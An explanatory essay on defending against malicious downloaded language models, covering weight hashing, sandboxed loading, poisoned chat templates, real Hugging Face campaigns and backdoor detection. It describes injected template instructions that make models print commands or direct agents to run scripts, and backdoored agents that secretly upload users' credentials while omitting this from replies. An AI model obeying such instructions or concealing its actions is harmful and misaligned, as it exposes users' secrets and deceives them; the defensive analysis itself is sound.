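To detect altered numbers, the researcher needs something to compare them with. The publisher could compute a cryptographic hash of each tensor and sign the list of hashes. After the conversion, a trusted program outside the sandbox would hash the tensors it received and compare the results with the signed list. Changing even one bit of a weight would change its tensor's hash.

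Signing the original pickle wouldn't be enough. An infected pickle contains both the model's numbers and the program that alters them, so it can match its signature and still produce a different model. Trail of Bits listed this as an advantage of Sleepy Pickle, because comparing files can't reveal a change that happens only in memory.

The hashes must also be computed from the numbers in their final form. If the conversion rounds four-byte numbers to two bytes, every hash will change even though the rounding is harmless. The trusted program can avoid this by taking the original four-byte numbers from the sandbox, checking them, and then rounding them itself.

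Appendix B of *BadEngram* (2026) describes a similar check that uses a signed list of the files in a model. The check accepted the original model and, after an attack, identified exactly the six tensors that had changed. It cannot detect a model that was malicious when the publisher signed it, a stolen signing key or changes made after the check. Hashing the researcher's 14 GB should take about a minute or less, since *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) estimates that hashing 100 GB on an ordinary processor can take several minutes.

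For many older pickles, nobody has published hashes of the tensors. PyTorch's usual format offers a partial substitute, because it stores the raw numbers separately from the pickle program. A trusted tool can read those numbers without running the program and compare them with what came out of the sandbox. This would reveal a change made during loading, like the one in Sleepy Pickle's first demonstration, but not a change the attacker made before uploading the file.

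A fine-tuned model has no reference to be checked against, because fine-tuning produces new numbers. A company in Li and colleagues' scenario could check the model it downloaded, find nothing wrong and still publish its own passwords in the model it fine-tunes. Its best protection is to remove secrets from the training data and keep unreviewed code out of the training process.

Checking only the weights also misses attacks in the code and files around them. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), the attacker combines genuine weights with a modified wrapper program. In *DiffusionHijack* (2026), the attacker controls an image generator through the code that supplies its random numbers, leaving the weights identical to the official release. *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes backdoors in a model's graph and recommends hashing the graph as well as the weights. The researcher's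 server avoids these attacks only if its code, configuration and template also come from a trusted source.

Even then, code in the server could change the weights after the check. *SILK* (2026) makes this point about hardware, where an attacker may alter data in memory after it passes a check at load time. An unreviewed forward method could do the same in software, so a signed reference gives little assurance while that method runs.

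### A fresh process for each user

If the custom code must stay in the server, starting a new process for each user enforces Lampson's rule against memory. Code in one user's process can't keep her prompts for the next user, provided the server also deletes any files the process wrote. Separate processes also prevent the batch attack, because each batch contains only one user's messages. For a server with a single user, the equivalent is a new process for each conversation.

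The altered weights come back with every new process, because each one loads them from the same file. The code can still copy something from a user's prompt and hide it in the reply to that user. This does no harm if only she reads the reply, but she may send it to someone or publish it. Meier and colleagues describe an attacker who emails the victim and waits for a response written with the model.

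Running a separate process for each user takes a lot of GPU memory. Each process normally needs its own 14 GB copy of the weights, so ten simultaneous users would need 140 GB. The server also loses the efficiency of batching users' requests together, and each user has to wait for the model to load. That may be acceptable for a small research group, but a public service would have a strong reason to review or replace the custom code instead.

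### Limiting memory and time

Loading needs memory and processor time, so code in the sandbox can waste both. A file can sometimes do this without containing a program. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-0897*, a crafted Keras file could crash Python by declaring a tensor with an extremely large shape. Keras tried to allocate memory for the declared shape, however large. A few bytes are enough to declare a million-by-million matrix, which would occupy 4 TB at four bytes per number. OSV's *CVE-2026-12570* (2026) describes a similar flaw that bypassed the fix for the first and affected versions up to 3.15.0.

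Some attackers want to use the processor themselves. In October 2026, Antipov reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that fake copies of the Qwen2 language model on Hugging Face mined cryptocurrency. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. Mining normally requires a connection to send the results to the attacker, so in the researcher's load stage, which has none, it would waste electricity but earn nothing.

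The operating system can enforce limits on memory, disk space and running time from outside the sandbox, where the code can't change them. With a memory limit, an oversized tensor makes one load fail without disrupting the rest of the machine. The limits must be high enough for legitimate loads, and malicious code can use everything they allow. If a normal conversion takes two minutes and the limit is ten, the code can add eight minutes to each attempt. It can also make every load fail, which resource limits can't prevent.

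Even after the load-time code has gone, the weights can waste resources too. *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025) describes SkipSponge, an attack that changes a trained model's parameters so that it uses more energy. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) lists related attacks, including one in which the attacker trains a language model not to end its answers. The server therefore needs its own limits. On the researcher's CPU, at three or four tokens a second, a cap of 500 tokens would stop a runaway answer after two or three minutes, but it would also cut off any legitimate answer that needed more.

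## Does a sandbox help when the harm comes from the model's output?

Suppose the researcher has discarded the developers' class and runs the weights with reviewed code, on a server with no credentials and no outgoing connections. She asks a question, and the reply begins with a command for her to paste into her terminal. If she does, the command runs outside the sandbox with all her permissions. The sandbox doesn't prevent this because the server only returned text, which it is allowed to do, and opened no forbidden file or connection.

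A model's output does nothing until a person or a program acts on it. In the containment condition, cl(G) includes anything that other programs will do for the sandboxed code. A program that runs whatever commands the model writes therefore adds its own permissions to cl(G). A user who pastes those commands into a terminal without understanding them has much the same effect.

### Chat templates that only add text

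A chat template normally adds markers to show who is speaking, but it can add any other text. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested templates that added a hidden instruction when the user's message contained a chosen phrase. The instruction went at the start of the conversation, where applications normally put their own instructions to the model. Without the phrase, the template produced exactly the same text as the original template.

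The team tried this on 18 models. When the hidden instruction asked for subtly wrong answers, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. The errors were plausible. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for him to go into medicine, when the correct answer was the priesthood. Results were similar in four inference programs, because each one runs the template before the model receives anything. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same kind of attack.

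Jinja's own sandbox doesn't prevent this, because these templates don't need the Python functions it blocks. Fogel and colleagues point out that software with the fix for the 2024 llama-cpp-python flaw is still exposed. They also uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, where the automatic scans didn't flag them.

An executable decoder can at least be read and replaced. Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing a model's template with the one its original developer published. The additions they hid were under ten lines long, and templates can run to hundreds, so comparing is more reliable than reading. Comparing every template on a hub would raise many false alarms, because people often customise templates for good reasons. But the researcher has only one model to check, and she can use the original template instead.

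### Two campaigns on Hugging Face

Attackers were already using this method by November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan for the security project Malspark that covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total.

All five were GGUF models. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 226,310 GGUF repositories, so the scan found about one malicious repository in 45,000. The real proportion may be higher, since attackers can disguise a template's logic from a scanner that looks for familiar patterns. The number of victims may be much lower than the title suggests. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (KIberblick, 2026) notes that the number of downloads is not the number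 of people, and that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

The larger campaign relied on users running a command that the model printed. An account called Mir2k published two models with 1,946 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Each file had a Windows trojan after its last tensor that could steal passwords and give the attacker control of the computer. Loaders ignored the trojan because they read only the parts of a GGUF file that its header lists. The templates were harmless until 26 November, days after the upload, when the attacker replaced them with templates that told the model to begin every reply with a command. If a user ran the command, it searched their folders for the model file, extracted the trojan and started it.

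The other campaign relied on a coding agent, a program that lets a model run commands to complete a task. An account called timdedid published three identical models, which together had 482 downloads. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false instruction for any agent with a shell to download and run a script. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

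| Step | Mir2k | timdedid | What a sandbox around loading could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the file | The loader ignores the trojan | Nothing unusual | Nothing, since no code breaks a rule |
| Build the prompt | The template adds an instruction | The template adds an instruction if the phrase appears | Nothing, since templates are supposed to add text |
| Produce the output | The model prints a command | The model asks the agent to run a command | Nothing, since the server is supposed to reply |
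| Act on the output | The user runs the command | The agent runs the command | Nothing directly, but it could hide the model file from Mir2k's command |

The last entry describes a lucky side effect. If the model file existed only on a microVM's virtual disk, Mir2k's command would have searched the user's folders and found nothing. An attacker could easily avoid this by printing a command that downloads the trojan instead.

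Converting the model would have been a better defence. A trusted program that copies only the listed tensors leaves out the trojan, and replacing the chat template with the original developer's removes the instruction. Safetensors protects against the trojan in the Mir2k attack, because its loader rejects a file with extra data at the end. But Düzgün notes that safetensors models also come with chat templates, which could still carry the instruction.

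timdedid's attack worked only if the model obeyed the instruction and the agent had permission to run the command, as KIberblick explains. Obedience varies. In one of Fogel and colleagues' tests, hidden instructions took over agents in 69% of attempts with one model and 61% with another, but only 19% with a third. The third model hadn't refused. It usually concentrated on the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning. A sandbox around loading affects neither the model's obedience nor the agent's permissions.

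By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. KIberblick found that a copy of one malicious file was still available from Ollama's model library, and people who had already downloaded the models still had them.

### Backdoors in the weights

Replacing the template does not remove the learned decoders, which are in the weights. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, then does something the attacker chose. Load-time code can alter weights to create a backdoor, but an attacker can also build one into the model before uploading it. Using safetensors, a clean loader and code review does not remove a backdoor that was already in the uploaded weights.

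In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built such a backdoor into models meant for agents. They fine-tuned the models on pairs of conversations that differed in the date given to the model. In the conversations dated 2026, the model carried out the user's request but also uploaded the user's credentials. The final reply was the same in both versions, so the models learned not to mention the upload. Once the date reached 2026, the models attempted the upload in at least 99.6% of requests. They scored much the same on ordinary benchmarks as models fine-tuned without the poisoned examples.

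An attacker may not need to train the model. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, created a backdoor in a model with 8 billion parameters by editing seven neurons. The edited model produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test cases that contained the trigger, and in none of the others. In a larger model, the success rate was at most 83.7%. An AI coding agent had come up with the method's central idea on its own in February 2026.

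### How reliably can auditors find a backdoor?

Black-box testing finds a backdoor only if the tester happens to supply the trigger, so researchers have looked for signs of backdoors that they can detect without guessing the trigger.

One way to look for a backdoor is to run the model and check for unusual behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that does this. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, so the scanner prompts the model to repeat fragments of those examples. It then tests which fragments make the model ignore the rest of the prompt and give an unusually predictable answer. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft warns that it may miss other backdoors.

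Another approach examines the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared suspect models with the model they came from and with several clean fine-tunes. The method measured how strongly the changed weights responded to each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The top result was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page summary of the weight changes and a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build a detector for their own attack. The detector needed no clean model for comparison.

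The table includes the results for Microsoft's scanner given in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

| Method | Backdoors found | Clean models flagged | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | Backdoors with varied outputs |
| Khilar's ranking | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a refined version | Found none when attackers designed around it |
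| Bulut's reviewer | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | Found none of 48 in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights |
| Zeng and colleagues' detector | 91.4% | 9.7% | Built for one kind of edit |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the models and attacks differed. Khilar's and Bulut's main results come from models with well under a billion parameters. Khilar tested an attacker who knew the method, and found that training a model to keep its score low hid the trigger without weakening the backdoor. Bulut didn't test this kind of attacker.

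*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader set of about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. The team tried thousands of candidate triggers on each model and ranked them by how often they caused the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. This result is optimistic because the team had included the real trigger among the candidates. Three methods that searched for a trigger from scratch never found it. They produced other strings that made the models misbehave, which shows that a model is easy to manipulate but not that someone planted a backdoor.

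*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases similar to the trigger of a well-known test model, but none of them set off the backdoor. Such phrases would give an auditor a useful lead but would not demonstrate harm.

Khilar summarises proofs that an attacker who constructs a model's weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient examination of those weights. The proofs cover simpler networks and image classifiers, not current language models. An attacker who has to install the backdoor by fine-tuning may have less freedom to hide it.

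Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor of the kind Zeng and colleagues' detector is designed to find. Out of 100,000 models, the detector would flag about 91 of the 100 with backdoors and about 9,690 of the 99,900 clean ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. A model that passed would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of having a backdoor, down from 1 in 1,000. This is a worthwhile improvement, but it may not hold if attackers have adapted to the detector. A researcher with valuable credentials still needs to limit what an undetected backdoor could do.

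### The boundary around tools

When a model uses a tool, it writes a request in a fixed format. A separate program, the harness, recognises the request, carries it out and returns the result to the model. The harness may run on the researcher's workstation while the model runs on a locked-down server. In that case, the sandbox restricts only the server, and the requested command runs with the harness's permissions.

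The sandbox for loading therefore has to restrict the code that came with the model, while the sandbox for tools has to restrict the programs that act on the model's requests. The tool sandbox needs its own list of allowed files, connections and credentials, based on the agent's task. In October 2026, *Model-as-a-Trojan* reported that a fine-tuned model with access to tools had leaked secrets through name lookups from an otherwise restricted environment.

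To see what tool limits change, suppose the researcher loads a model with Pallakonda and colleagues' backdoor, and the date reaches 2026. If she uses it as a plain chatbot, no harness would carry out a request to upload her credentials, even if the model wrote one. If she connects it to a shell under her own account, it would attempt about 996 uploads over 1,000 requests, and one success would be enough to expose her keys.

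Finally, she moves the shell into a sandbox containing a copy of one project, with no credentials or network access.

| Setup | What happens to the upload request | Worst the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Nothing acts on it | Mislead her in its replies |
| Shell under her account | It runs and sends her credentials | Anything she could do from a terminal |
| Shell in a sandbox with one project | It runs but has nothing to send and no connection | Damage the copy or write harmful code in it |

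The weights are the same in all three rows, so putting the shell in a sandbox would not change how often the model attempts the upload. If she later gave it credentials and a connection, it could leak the credentials at the next request. Zeng and colleagues likewise conclude that an agent's permissions, not the number of edited neurons, determine how much damage the backdoor can do.

An agent's output can also carry harm out of the tool sandbox. Fogel and colleagues showed this with a coding agent that built a web application. When the developer asked it to make the application production ready, the poisoned template caused it to add a link to the attacker's script. The script later ran in a visitor's browser and stole login credentials. Limiting the agent's file access wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent had to be able to write web pages, so someone has to review the code before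 it leaves the sandbox.

In another of their demonstrations, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to an attacker and then completed the purchase normally. A sandbox that allowed connections only to the shop would probably have blocked the leak, provided the shop's site couldn't pass the details on. It wouldn't have stopped the agent from ordering the wrong item, because the agent's task was to place orders.

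A defender can also check each request before the harness carries it out. Pallakonda and colleagues used a small classifier to screen requests and a language model to judge the suspicious ones against what the user had asked for. Together they caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate requests. All the malicious requests contained the same command, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would handle other attacks. Human approval is another option, but the team expects users to start approving requests automatically once a model has been right for a while.

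### Is it still worth sandboxing the load?

A sandbox around loading is largely pointless for protecting credentials in one common setup, where someone loads a model in a microVM and connects it to a shell under her own account. The microVM keeps the model's code away from her credentials, but commands in the model's output can still reach them through the shell, and an attacker needs only one route.

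But limiting the tools doesn't limit load-time code. That code runs inside the model server and doesn't have to send requests through the harness, so a monitor that checks tool requests wouldn't detect it. Attackers still use load-time code. JFrog reported its set of malicious models only two days before Malspark's scan, according to ThreatRoundup. The attack JFrog reported didn't need a trigger, a model that follows instructions or a user willing to paste a command. It would have worked even against someone who only wanted a chatbot, whereas a backdoor like Pallakonda and colleagues' needs a tool to steal anything from the user's computer.

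Loading a model in a sandbox also makes it safer to look for backdoors. Microsoft's scanner and the tests in *ToxScreen* have to run the suspect model. Bulut found that a reviewer missed all 48 backdoored adapters when it read their weights but caught 41 when it compared their outputs with the original model's. An auditor can make these comparisons in a sandbox with no tools attached to the model, so that a triggered backdoor produces only text.

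Putting the model server and the shell in one sandbox would be simpler, but any load-time code left in the server could then use whatever the shell needs, such as the researcher's project files or a connection for installing packages. With separate sandboxes, that code can reach the project only through model output that the agent acts on, and the harness can check or refuse each request.
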